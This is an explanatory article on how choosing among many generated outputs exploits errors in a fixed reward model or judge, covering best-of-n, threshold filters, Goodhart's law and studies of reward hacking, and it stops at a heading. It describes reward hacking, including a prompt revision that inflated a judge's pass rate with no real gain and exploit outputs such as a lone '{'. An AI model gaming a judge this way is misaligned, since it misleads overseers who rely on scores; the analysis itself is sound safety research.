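# How selection among many generated outputs exploits a fixed learned judge

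## Generators, judges and what counts as an exploit

Selection by a learned judge can get good outputs from a source that also produces bad ones. The source generates many candidates, a trained model scores them, and the scores determine which ones people see. Chatbots, spam filters and recommendation feeds all work partly this way. Because the scores contain errors, the selected candidates can be ones the judge overrates, even when nobody has trained anything to fool it.

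Suppose a program has a language model answer the same arithmetic problem a hundred times. A reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scores each draft. In effect, it gives one point for a correct answer and half a point for every hundred words. Most drafts are correct and 100 to 200 words long, so they score between 1.5 and 2. One draft rambles for 450 words and gets the answer wrong, but it scores 2.25, so the program returns it. Nobody has altered the language model, which produced only one such draft in a hundred tries. If the program had generated five drafts instead, that one probably wouldn't have been among them.

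Real judges can favour longer responses in this way, though the numbers here are invented. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) attributes the bias to training data in which longer responses are overrepresented among those that annotators chose. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists bold text, exclamation marks and paragraph breaks as further features that can sway a score. Some judges favour short answers instead. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues gave five reward models a right and a wrong answer to school mathematics problems, then padded the right answer from about 170 words to about 480. An older model, built on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance at ordinary lengths but much better once the right answer was long. Several newer models, whose makers had curated the data to remove the preference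 for verbosity, scored short wrong answers above long right ones.

The language model in the example is the *generator*, which here means anything that produces candidate outputs, including a spammer or a person who makes videos. The reward model is the *judge*, a learned model that scores outputs or just accepts or rejects them. Its *score* stands in for *true quality*, which is whatever the selector wants. Experimenters measure true quality with an answer key, human raters or a stronger reference judge. An *exploit* is a kind of output that the judge scores far above its true quality, such as the long wrong answers in the example. A single lucky score doesn't count because it is only noise, while a kind of output can recur and others can copy it.

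A judge is *fixed* if nobody updates it during selection. Candidates are *easy to produce* if making one more takes few resources compared with improving the generator. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for selecting among a language model's outputs: retraining is expensive, while extra sampling runs in parallel and needs no change to the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour).

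### How a reward model gets its scores

People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one or to grade one on a scale, so developers collect comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on chatbot answers, in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, in full sentences, and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer, but it was also many times longer, and no training procedure could identify from this one pair which of its features led to the preference.

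The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores r:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

An output has a predicted probability of 50 per cent of being chosen over another with the same score, 73 per cent if its score is one point higher and 88 per cent if it is two points higher. The developer usually takes a pretrained language model, replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjusts the whole model until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Adding ten points to every score would leave the fit unchanged, as Liu and colleagues point out, because the comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

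### Keeping the best, keeping the passable, and training

*Best-of-n*, the rule in the opening example, draws n outputs from one generator and keeps the one with the highest score. It always returns an output, and its winners come from the *tail*, the extreme upper end of the generator's scores. Gui and colleagues calculate that at n = 64, about half of all winners come from the top 1 per cent. The judge's errors in that top 1 per cent therefore matter far more than its average accuracy.

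A *threshold filter* keeps every output whose score passes a set threshold. Spam filters and programs that clean training data work this way. The number of outputs kept depends on the scores in each pool. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) simulates 100 candidates competing for 10 places. Taking the top ten would fill every place, but a perfectly centred threshold fills only 88 per cent of them, because the number of candidates who pass varies from pool to pool. If the pool's average drifts by one standard deviation, the threshold fills 67 per cent.

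When only the top scorer survives, its expected error grows with the size of the pool. With a fixed bar, the expected error and average quality of accepted messages stay the same as the pool grows, so long as the candidates come from the same source. But a pool of a million lets through a thousand times as many bad messages as a pool of a thousand.

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses the same score to change the generator itself. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three stages, outlined in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). The developer first trains a language model to follow questions, then collects preferences and fits a reward model to them, and finally runs RL. In that last stage, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more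 likely. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs a piece of code, so no learned judge is involved.

When developers use RL to raise a language model's score, they usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. They measure this distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of how many times more likely each possible output has become, weighted by the output's new probability. With natural logarithms, the result is in *nats*.

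If a generator gives a short answer half the time and a long one half the time, and the judge always scores the long answer higher, best-of-2 returns a short answer only when both draws are short. The share of long answers therefore rises from one half to three quarters, and the KL divergence is 0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5, or about 0.13 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n for the KL divergence of best-of-n, which is exact if no two outputs ever tie. For the hundred drafts in the opening example, the formula gives 3.6 nats. Ties make the true figure lower, as with the short and long answers.

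A small KL divergence does not guarantee safety, because it measures how far the output distribution has moved, not whether it has moved towards the judge's mistakes. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) constructs a generator with three equally likely outputs. All are worthless, but the judge wrongly scores one at 1 and correctly scores the others at 0. Raising the overrated output's probability from a third to 40 per cent, and lowering that of one other output to match, gives a divergence of 0.013 nats. Shifting most of the probability to one of the correctly scored outputs gives a divergence of 0.28 nats, over twenty times as much, but makes the exploit rarer.

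### One round, many rounds, and gradients

A single round of selection does not change the generator. Best-of-n can only return outputs that the generator could already produce, and each new run samples from the same distribution. A program that draws a hundred outputs will almost never find an exploit that the generator produces once in a billion draws.

*Repeated selection* removes that limit. Someone copies or varies the outputs that scored well in one round to produce the next. A spammer does this by noticing which message got through and sending variations on it, and a developer does it by repeatedly revising a prompt and keeping whichever version scores best. Neither needs to change any model's weights. Wahi reports that one such prompt revision in a production system raised a judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The revised prompt contained vocabulary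 that the judge favoured. The system's precision at its real task, finding defects, did not change.

Gradient training, the usual method in RL, changes the weights in many small steps in whichever direction raises the expected score. It can make outputs common that were previously too rare to find with any practical amount of sampling. These outputs were not strictly impossible before training, because a language model in principle gives some probability to every string of text.

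Not everyone draws these boundaries the same way. Wahi groups repeated prompt revision with weight training as adaptation to a fixed evaluator, and separates both from one-off selection and from the case in which someone also repairs the judge as its errors come to light. Separating prompt revision from weight training is useful here because prompt revision leaves behind a text or habit that anyone can copy, while weight training leaves behind a changed model.

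### Reward hacking and harmless error

The prompt revision is an instance of *reward hacking* because it raised the score through the judge's errors, without the intended gain in true quality. Reward hacking requires neither intent nor a fall in true quality. A program that sorts a hundred drafts by score and returns the top one can do it without any information about the judge's errors. When true quality falls while the score keeps rising, that stage is called *overoptimisation*.

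Selection cannot exploit some of a judge's errors. If a judge scores every answer to a question exactly 0.2 too high, every score is wrong, but the ranking is perfect and best-of-n returns the same draft as it would under the true values. Wahi makes this point about adding a constant, and Gui and colleagues prove more generally that best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so any distortion that preserves the order is harmless. An added constant does not affect RL either, since it raises the expected score of every possible set of weights equally. But stretching the scores does affect RL, where doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty on KL divergence.

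A threshold filter is the exception. If the threshold is 0.8 and every score is 0.2 too high, outputs worth only 0.6 pass. Raising the threshold fixes this, which is easy once someone has noticed the error. Uneven errors cause trouble under every rule because they favour some outputs over others for reasons unrelated to quality, as the half-point per hundred words did.

### Goodhart's law

The general name for this problem, Goodhart's law, comes from economics. In 1975, Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it for control. The familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the reformulation in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it in 1997. In *Categorizing Variants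 of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that the slogan combines.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If a score is true quality plus random error, the top-scoring draft is probably both good and lucky. When quality and error follow bell curves of equal width, a draft that scores two points above the mean is, on average, only one point better than the mean, so selection still improves quality, but by less than the scores suggest. An online reply, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that this is not Goodhart's law at all. The objection has some merit, since with this kind of noise the highest-scoring draft is still the best bet.

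*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches outputs unlike those for which the measure was reliable. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers where longer was always better. The model keeps giving longer answers higher scores, even at lengths where extra words no longer help. They expect this mechanism to explain most of the decline in true quality they measured under heavy optimisation.

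*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone raises the measure directly and the goal does not improve. Informative answers tend to be long, so length predicts quality, but telling a generator to write more produces padding.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the possibly apocryphal story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. A spammer who studies which words a filter lets through is a plainer example.

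In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, which is a threshold filter, selection alone can produce only regressional and extremal effects. Causal effects require an intervention, such as rewriting the prompt. Gao and colleagues use "causal" more loosely, to include cases where selection merely picks answers that are long but no better. Under the stricter definition, the opening example of a hundred drafts involves only regressional and extremal effects, because nobody intervened and the language model had no stake in the result. Causal and adversarial effects also arise once people can see which outputs a judge accepts and can profit by supplying more of them.

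## How picking the highest score finds a judge's errors

Best-of-n can return an exploit only if one turns up among the n draws. Suppose a generator produces a particular exploit once in 5,000 draws and the judge accepts it half the time. The generator's *propensity* for the exploit is then 0.0002, the judge's *false-positive rate* on it is 0.5, and their product, the *exposure*, is 0.0001, or about one accepted exploit per 10,000 draws.

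Call the exposure e. A single draw has a chance of 1 − e of being something else, so n independent draws all miss the exploit with probability (1 − e)^n. Therefore

P(at least one accepted exploit in n draws) = 1 − (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.0001, the chance is about 1 per cent for 100 draws, 10 per cent for 1,000 and 63 per cent for 10,000. It grows nearly in proportion to n as long as n is well below 1/e. At 3/e draws, or 30,000 here, it reaches 95 per cent.

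Exposures this low are realistic. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) sampled a small language model eight times on each of 21,845 mathematics problems before training it. Only 19 of the 174,760 responses used any of 14 known kinds of exploit, such as answering with a lone "{" or "Thought process:". That is a propensity of about 0.00011, and the exposure could be no higher even if a judge accepted all 19.

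An average like this can mislead if exploits cluster on particular prompts. Suppose accepted exploits make up one draw in a hundred on 1 per cent of prompts and never occur on the rest. The average exposure is still 0.0001, so for n = 1,000 the formula gives an exploit on about 10 per cent of prompts. But 1,000 draws would include an exploit on practically every susceptible prompt and on none of the others, so the true figure is 1 per cent, and raising n further would hardly change it.

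Whether an exploit in the pool gets selected depends on the selection rule, and a judge that only accepts or rejects gives some protection. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports tests of a judge that marks each step of a mathematical solution as right or wrong. The judge approved 95 per cent of the right steps, but also 69 per cent of the wrong ones. Of the steps it approved, 89 per cent were right, mainly because most steps in the test were right. If only half the candidates were right and the judge's two rates stayed the same, 58 per cent of the approved ones would be right. As with any fixed threshold, that share would not depend on the number of candidates.

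Keeping the top scorer removes that protection because the approved candidates now compete on score. If the judge scores some kind of exploit above every honest output, a single one in the pool is enough to win, so the formula above gives the chance of returning an exploit as well as the chance of finding one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions. When several bidders estimate an item's value, the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated it, so the winner overpays.

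### Where the winner comes from

Most outputs are neither plain exploits nor perfectly scored, so a fuller account has to cover the whole range of scores. An output's *quantile*, u, is the share of the generator's draws for the same prompt that score below it, so u = 0.99 marks the start of the top 1 per cent. Q(u) is the average true quality of the outputs at quantile u. If the judge ranks outputs perfectly, Q never falls as u increases. If its scores have nothing to do with quality, Q is flat. If it overrates the outputs it scores highest, Q falls as u approaches 1.

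The best of n draws lies below u only if all n of them do, which has probability u^n. The rate at which that probability grows with u is n u^(n−1), and this is the density of the winner's quantile: it tells us how often winners come from each part of the line. Weighting Q by this density and adding up gives the average true quality of the returned output, V(n):

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n u^(n−1) du

Gui and colleagues build their analysis on this identity, which they credit to earlier work, including that of Khalaf and colleagues. It assumes that no two outputs tie. When n = 1, the density is 1 everywhere and V(1) is the generator's average quality. As n grows, the density concentrates at the right-hand end. At n = 64, the top 1 per cent supplies about half of all winners, because the chance that no draw lands there is 0.99^64, or 53 per cent. At n = 256, its share is 92 per cent. With ten draws,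 only one winner in 1,024 comes from the bottom half of the line, so a judge's skill at telling bad outputs from mediocre ones soon stops mattering.

The identity also gives the value of one more candidate. A new draw changes the result only if it beats the current leader, and the change in true quality is then the difference in Q between the two positions. Gui and colleagues show that the average gain from adding a candidate to a pool of n is

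V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫ u^n (1 − u) dQ(u)

Here dQ(u) is the small change in Q at u. The factor u^n is the chance that all the earlier draws fell below u, and 1 − u is the chance that the new one lands above u. Their product is largest at u = n/(n + 1). The effect of adding a 65th candidate therefore depends mostly on how Q changes around the 98.5th percentile. The extra draw helps if true quality is still rising there and hurts if it has begun to fall. Which happens depends on how the judge's errors are distributed, especially on how often very large errors occur.

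### A worked example with five outputs

Wahi gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A generator has five possible outputs. Judge A scores three of them fairly accurately but badly overrates the two rarest. Output 3 is the best of the five, but the judge scores outputs 4 and 5 higher.

Let F be the total probability of an output and all lower-scoring outputs, and let F′ be the total for the lower-scoring outputs alone. The output wins if all n draws score at or below it but not all score strictly below it, which has probability F^n − F′^n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* for any generator with finitely many outputs and distinct scores. For output 3, F is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.16 = 0.96 and F′ is 0.8, so at n = 10 it wins with probability 0.96^10 − 0.8^10, or 55.7 per cent. The column for n = 1 shows the generator's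 own probabilities.

| Output | True quality | Judge A's score | Wins at n = 1 | Wins at n = 10 | Wins at n = 100 | Wins at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 50.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 30.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 16.0% | 55.7% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 3.5% | 28.6% | 58.9% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
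| **Average true quality** | | | **0.31** | **0.67** | **0.29** | **0.10** |
| **Average score** | | | **0.30** | **0.81** | **0.95** | **1.00** |

The first few draws improve the selected output considerably. Half of the generator's outputs are worthless, but the judge correctly ranks them lowest, so with ten draws one is almost never selected. Average true quality peaks at 0.68 when n = 8. After that, output 3, which is good, loses more and more often to output 4, and later output 4 loses to output 5, which is rarer and worse. By n = 90, the selected output is worse on average than a single random draw. Its average score rises throughout, so someone who saw only the scores would have no reason to stop increasing n.

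No output scores higher than output 5, so output 5 wins whenever it appears. Its 39.4 per cent at n = 100 therefore matches the formula for finding an exploit with e = 0.005.

Which output the judge gets wrong matters as much as the size of the error. Wahi keeps the same generator and true qualities but switches to judge B, which gives the worthless output 1 its highest score, 0.90, and scores the other four almost correctly. Output 1 makes up half of all draws, so best-of-2 returns it three times out of four. Average true quality falls from 0.31 with one draw to 0.18 with two, while the average score rises from 0.75 to 0.85. At n = 10, average true quality is about 0.001, and no n above 1 does better than a single draw.

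Judge B's errors would be easy to detect, however, since its scores on ordinary draws from the generator are wrong by 0.46 on average. Judge A's are wrong by only 0.05, because the outputs it overrates make up 4 per cent of draws. Judge A would pass a test on ordinary outputs, but a program that then used it to choose among a thousand candidates would nearly always return output 5.

### KL divergence and the size of the error

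The density of the winner's quantile also shows where the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n comes from. Best-of-n makes an output at quantile u more likely by a factor of n u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor among the winners, which is ln n plus n − 1 times their average value of ln u. For the highest of n draws, ln u averages −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

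The formula gives 1.4 nats at n = 10 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues prove that in general it is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. Ties can make the true divergence much smaller. For the generator in the previous section that gives short and long answers equally often, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

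These numbers look small partly because they are logarithms. At n = 1,000, a divergence of under 6 nats accompanies an almost thousandfold increase in the probability of the highest-scoring outputs. The change looks much larger when the divergence is reversed, so that it measures how much rarer best-of-n makes the generator's ordinary outputs. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − ln n for this reversed divergence. At n = 100, the bound is 94 nats, compared with 3.6 for the usual measure.

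The divergence also doesn't indicate whether true quality has risen or fallen. In the five-output example at n = 10, the divergence is 1.29 nats under judge A, where true quality has more than doubled, but only 0.69 nats under judge B, where true quality has fallen almost to zero.

Wahi derives a limit on the error from the divergence alone. The judge's error on an output is its score minus the output's true quality, and M is the width of the range these errors cover. Changing the output distribution by a given KL divergence can raise the average error by at most M × √(KL/2). For judge B, M is 0.95, so at n = 10 the limit is 0.56, and the actual increase is 0.46. If M is 1 and the KL comes from the divergence formula, the limit is 0.31 for best-of-2 and 0.84 for best-of-10. From n = 20 onwards it exceeds 1 and is no longer useful, because the average error cannot rise by more than M.

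Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure error by how often the judge misranks two outputs drawn from the generator, which is closer to how developers train and test reward models. They then compare the winner of best-of-n with a fresh draw. An output can win only if at least one of the n draws produces it, so it is at most n times as likely to win as to appear in a single draw. The judge is therefore at most n times as likely to misrank this pair as a pair of ordinary draws.

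Judge A ranks 3.7 per cent of random pairs wrongly. At n = 10, the n-fold limit on its error rate when comparing the winner with a fresh draw is 37 per cent, and the actual rate is 18 per cent. At n = 27 the limit reaches 100 per cent, so it no longer constrains the error rate. At n = 100 the judge gets 47 per cent of these comparisons wrong, although neither the judge nor the generator has changed.

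Best-of-n can still be a good rule. When n is too small, the pool may contain no good output, and Sriraman and Block treat the choice of n as a trade-off between that risk and the judge's errors. They measure success by the win rate, which is how often the returned output is truly better than a fresh draw. They prove that, with n chosen well, best-of-n comes within a logarithmic factor of the best guarantee available to any method that only samples the generator and uses the judge's scores. But choosing n well requires information about true quality that the scores do not contain.

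### Defects in the invisible tail

Gui and colleagues prove a lemma, which they call "invisible tails", about how long a defect can stay hidden. Suppose two judges rank the same generator's outputs, and their curves Q are identical except in the top fraction d of scores. With n draws, the average true quality they deliver can differ by at most

(range of true quality) × (1 − (1 − d)^n)

The range is the best possible quality minus the worst. The second factor has the same form as the chance of finding an exploit because the judges can differ only if at least one draw lands in the top fraction d. If the defect affects the top 0.1 per cent, the factor is about 1 per cent at n = 10, 10 per cent at n = 100 and 63 per cent at n = 1,000, which is 1/d. The limit is exact when the two curves differ by the full range everywhere in the affected part.

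A judge can be accurate on random pairs of outputs, and work well when selecting from a few, but fail when selecting from many. Suppose, for example, that an output's true quality equals its quantile in the judge's scores, except that the top 1 per cent of outputs are worthless. The average quality of a single draw is then 0.49, compared with 0.50 without the defect. Picking the highest score raises the average to 0.81 with ten draws, but it falls to 0.51 with 64 and 0.08 with 256. Without the defect, it would be above 0.98 in both of the last two cases. This judge still picks the better of two random outputs about 98 per cent of the time.

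Khalaf and colleagues built a similar defect into an experiment with real text. They used a small language model, Pythia-1.4B, to generate 60,000 responses to one prompt, and scored them with a reward model. They defined true quality as equal to the score, except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. As n increased, the true quality of the selected responses rose and then fell. Even when they confined the defect to the top 5 per cent of responses, a well-tuned, less greedy rule achieved about 10 per cent higher true quality than best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onwards. By the lemma, a defect of that width should begin to matter substantially around n = 20. Because they designed the defect, the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often real reward models fail this way.

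Ordinary benchmarks are bad at finding such defects because they report averages, such as the share of pairs a reward model ranks correctly. A test on 1,000 random outputs for a prompt includes, on average, only one from the top 0.1 per cent by score, the group that supplies most of the winners at n = 1,000. A tester can do better by generating a large pool, sorting it by score and checking the top outputs against an answer key.

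Even that gives no assurance about larger pools. Gui and colleagues prove that for any judge and any pool size, there is another judge whose best-of-n results are arbitrarily close up to that size, but whose selected outputs eventually fall back to average quality as n grows. They therefore warn against assuming that results that improve with n will keep improving. If a small share of outputs receives wildly wrong scores, halving that share only doubles the range of n over which the problem can stay hidden.

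Average accuracy can still be a useful warning sign. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, with 32 responses per prompt, and tried to predict where choosing among fewer responses would improve results on held-out data. They compared two predictors, the model's accuracy at ranking responses and a direct check of true quality among the top-scoring eighth. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranking accuracy scored 0.97 and the direct check 0.98, a difference within sampling error. Each combination supplied two test cases, and choosing among fewer responses helped in only nine of the 130, so the comparison rests on few failures. It also covers only pools of 32, in which a defect confined to the top-scoring 0.1 per cent of responses could affect at most about 3 per cent of selections.

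## When more candidates make the chosen output worse

Whether drawing more candidates leads to exploitation depends on the judge. With some judges, the true quality of the best-of-n output keeps rising however large n becomes, while with others it starts falling with the second candidate. Keeping every candidate above a fixed score, instead of only the top scorer, creates a different problem.

### Four patterns

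Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways in which true quality can change as n grows: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. A perfect judge produces a steady rise. In the earlier example with five outputs, judge A's winners improved until n = 8 and then got worse, while judge B's got worse from the start.

The average quality of the chosen output can fall and then rise as the number of candidates grows, a pattern Khalaf and colleagues call "reward grokking". Suppose half of a generator's drafts are plain, with a quality of 0.5, 49 per cent are padded, with a quality of 0.2, and 1 per cent are excellent, with a quality of 1. The judge wrongly scores padded drafts above plain ones but correctly scores excellent ones highest. A single draft has an average quality of 0.36. With five drafts, the judge usually picks a padded one, and the average falls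 to 0.25. It returns to 0.36 with 22 drafts and reaches 0.71 with 100. Someone who tested only small pools would conclude that the judge was useless.

Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem states that true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. They call it "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows all four patterns, including the two that end with quality rising. If the theorem's claim were always true, a tester who saw quality start to fall could safely stop increasing n.

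They state this for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. Gui and colleagues prove a more careful version. Let Q be the average true quality at each quantile of the judge's scores. As n grows, the average quality of the output chosen by best-of-n cannot switch between rising and falling more often than Q does, but if Q switches several times, the average can too. Suppose outputs are worthless in the bottom half of scores, good from there to the 95th percentile, worthless from there to the 99.9th, and good above that. Counting a good output as 1 and a worthless one as 0, average quality is 0.76 at n = 4, 0.09 at n = 78 and 0.63 at n = 1,000. A curve like this can arise when a tester averages over many prompts, because quality may peak at small n on easy prompts and at large n on hard ones.

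Khalaf and colleagues also try to predict the pattern from the slope of Q at its two ends. For a curve with one turn, the slope at the top shows what happens when n is large. The slope at the bottom is a less reliable guide to small n, because the change from one draw to two depends mostly on the middle of the curve. If Q climbs from 0 to 1 over the lowest fifth of scores and then falls steadily back to 0, the slopes predict a rise followed by a fall, but average Q drops from 0.5 for a single draw to 0.4 for the best of two.

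### How fast large errors become rare

Gui and colleagues work out which pattern to expect from different kinds of error. In their basic model, quality has a maximum, and a score is true quality plus an error independent of quality. A very high score can then come from a good output or a large error. Which explanation is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose half of all outputs are good, with a true quality of 1, and half are bad, with a true quality of 0. An output that scores s has an error of s − 1 if it is good and s if it is bad. If p(x) is the relative frequency of errors of size x, then

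odds that the output is good = p(s − 1) / p(s)

The table applies this to four kinds of error. In the last row, errors do depend on quality, and they are spread twice as widely for bad outputs as for good ones.

| Kind of error | Good at score 2 | Good at score 5 | Good at score 10 | Good at score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 99% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
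| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 68% | 60% | 51% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 for good outputs and 2 for bad | 67% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |

*Gaussian* errors follow the bell curve, on which each further step outwards is rarer by a larger factor than the last. An error of 5 standard deviations is 90 times rarer than an error of 4, and an error of 10 is about 13,000 times rarer than an error of 9. A bad output therefore almost never gets the highest scores, and quality keeps rising towards its maximum as the pool grows. But each further gain requires many more candidates, because large pools contain only slightly larger errors than small ones. One error in a hundred exceeds 2.3 standard deviations, and one in a million exceeds 4.8.

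Laplace errors become rarer by the same factor with each equal increase in size. A score of 100 is then no better evidence of quality than a score of 2, so the share of good outputs from best-of-n levels off, at 73 per cent in this example. A more accurate judge raises this limit, and halving the size of the errors would bring it to 88 per cent.

Errors have *heavy tails* if very large ones are not much rarer than large ones, as with Student's t distribution. In the table's example, an error of 100 is only 4 per cent less frequent than an error of 99. An extreme score means that the error was extreme, and good and bad outputs are equally likely to have such errors. So although selection helps at first, the winner's average quality falls back to that of a random draw as n grows. Gui and colleagues calculate a best pool size of 11 for this example. They also show that mixing a small share of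 heavy-tailed errors with Gaussian ones is enough to cause the same eventual fall.

In all three of these cases the errors are independent of quality, so at worst selection achieves nothing in the long run. If the judge's errors vary most on bad outputs, selection can do lasting harm, even when the errors are Gaussian. To score 5 in the table's last row, a good output needs an error of four standard deviations, while a bad one needs only two and a half. The judge still ranks a good output above a bad one 67 per cent of the time. Best-of-2 returns a good output 59 per cent of the time, but best-of-100 only 11 per cent, and the figure goes to zero as n grows. Gui and colleagues prove that with Gaussian errors of unequal spread, the winner ends up at whichever quality level has the widest errors. If that is the highest level, selection works perfectly in the limit.

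### Simulated judges and real ones

Gui and colleagues first checked these predictions by simulating all 162 combinations of three distributions of true quality, nine kinds of error and six levels of correlation between score and quality, up to n = 512. With their main distribution of quality, they found no decline in quality under Gaussian or Laplace errors. Under the four kinds of error with the heaviest tails, quality declined at every level of correlation. Errors with only slightly heavy tails caused no decline by n = 512, although the theory predicts one at larger n.

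A more accurate judge postponed the decline but did not prevent it. With the heaviest tails, raising the judge's correlation with quality from 0.5 to 0.95 raised the best n from 12 to 32 and reduced the later loss of quality from 0.50 to 0.30, on a scale about 3.5 wide. In six other cases, the judge's errors were largest on bad outputs. Quality declined in four of these, and in the worst one, best-of-512 selection did worse than choosing at random. The judge in one of those four cases ranked 83 per cent of random pairs correctly.

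The simulations confirm the mathematics, but they don't show what kinds of error real judges make. To find out, Gui and colleagues had the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from the MATH-500 benchmark and 1,319 school problems from GSM8K. Four reward models scored each answer twice, once with the question and once without it.

Only one of the 16 combinations showed a clear decline. When the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored MATH-500 answers without seeing the questions, accuracy (the share of chosen answers that were correct) peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points by n = 256. When the same model saw the questions, accuracy peaked at n = 64, and the later drop was within sampling error.

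The missing question is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the decline. When the researchers replaced each question with a placeholder but kept the usual chat format, the decline became too small to distinguish from zero. In the answer-only condition, they had presented the answer as though a user had written it, so Tulu was scoring text in an unfamiliar format as well as without a question. Its top-scoring 1 per cent of answers were shorter than the rest, so it wasn't simply rewarding length. Those answers were also less likely to contain a marked final answer.

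Their broadest evidence comes from public data on 13 reward models and five tasks, the 65 combinations mentioned earlier, with 32 responses per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average in only six combinations, all involving MBPP+, a set of short Python programming tasks. One reward model, Eurus-7B, clearly rose and then fell, doing best at n = 2 and losing 6 percentage points by n = 32. Three others did best with a single draw. By n = 32, Nemotron-340B had lost 8 points, and Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B had each lost 17. The remaining two dropped by about 4 points, which could have been chance given how many combinations the researchers tested.

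The highest-scoring wrong programs looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13 per cent longer, and more likely to run without syntax errors and to include a description of what the function does. The result also depended on which model wrote the programs. The eighth that Eurus-7B scored highest was 13 percentage points better than average when Llama 3 8B wrote the programs, and 13 points worse than average when Claude 3 Haiku wrote them.

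An ordinary accuracy test would have exposed these failures, because none of the six reward models ranked more than 54 per cent of MBPP+ pairs correctly and four did worse than chance. The data therefore provide little evidence about judges that are accurate on average but fail at the extremes. The models that wrote the responses also date from 2024. Of the nine held-out tests in which choosing among fewer responses helped, eight came from MBPP+, which tests code, and one from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

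### Keeping whatever passes a test

All of these declines come from choosing the highest-scoring output. Accepting any output that passes a fixed test avoids them, under certain assumptions.

Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training an AI model, and only one idea in ten produces a model that behaves as intended. A test passes 90 per cent of good models and fails 90 per cent of bad ones. The developer trains a model using a random idea, tests it, throws it away if it fails, and repeats until one passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this model is good is

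P(good | passes) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

The test stays as informative as it was before the developer used it to search for a model that passes, however many models fail, because each new model is a fresh draw with the same chances. If the developer had instead trained one model until it passed, the training might only have turned detectable faults into undetectable ones, and the probability could have stayed at 10 per cent.

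The test has to be reasonably good for resampling to be worthwhile. If 1 per cent of models are good, and good ones are twice as likely to pass as bad ones, only about 2 per cent of the models that pass will be good.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the matching formula for a program that draws N outputs and returns one at random from those a judge accepts. If a is the chance that a draw is both good and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all, then

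P(returned output is good) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the *precision*, the share of accepted outputs that are good, and the second is the chance that anything passes. With the developer's figures of a = 0.09 and s = 0.18, the chance of returning a good output is 9 per cent for one draw, 43 per cent for ten and never more than 50 per cent. Unlike best-of-n, this rule cannot get worse as N grows.

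The result is still idealised because it requires a fixed pass mark, independent draws from one source and candidates that do not respond to the test. Using more tests adds the assumption that they don't all make the same mistakes.

#### A fixed pass mark

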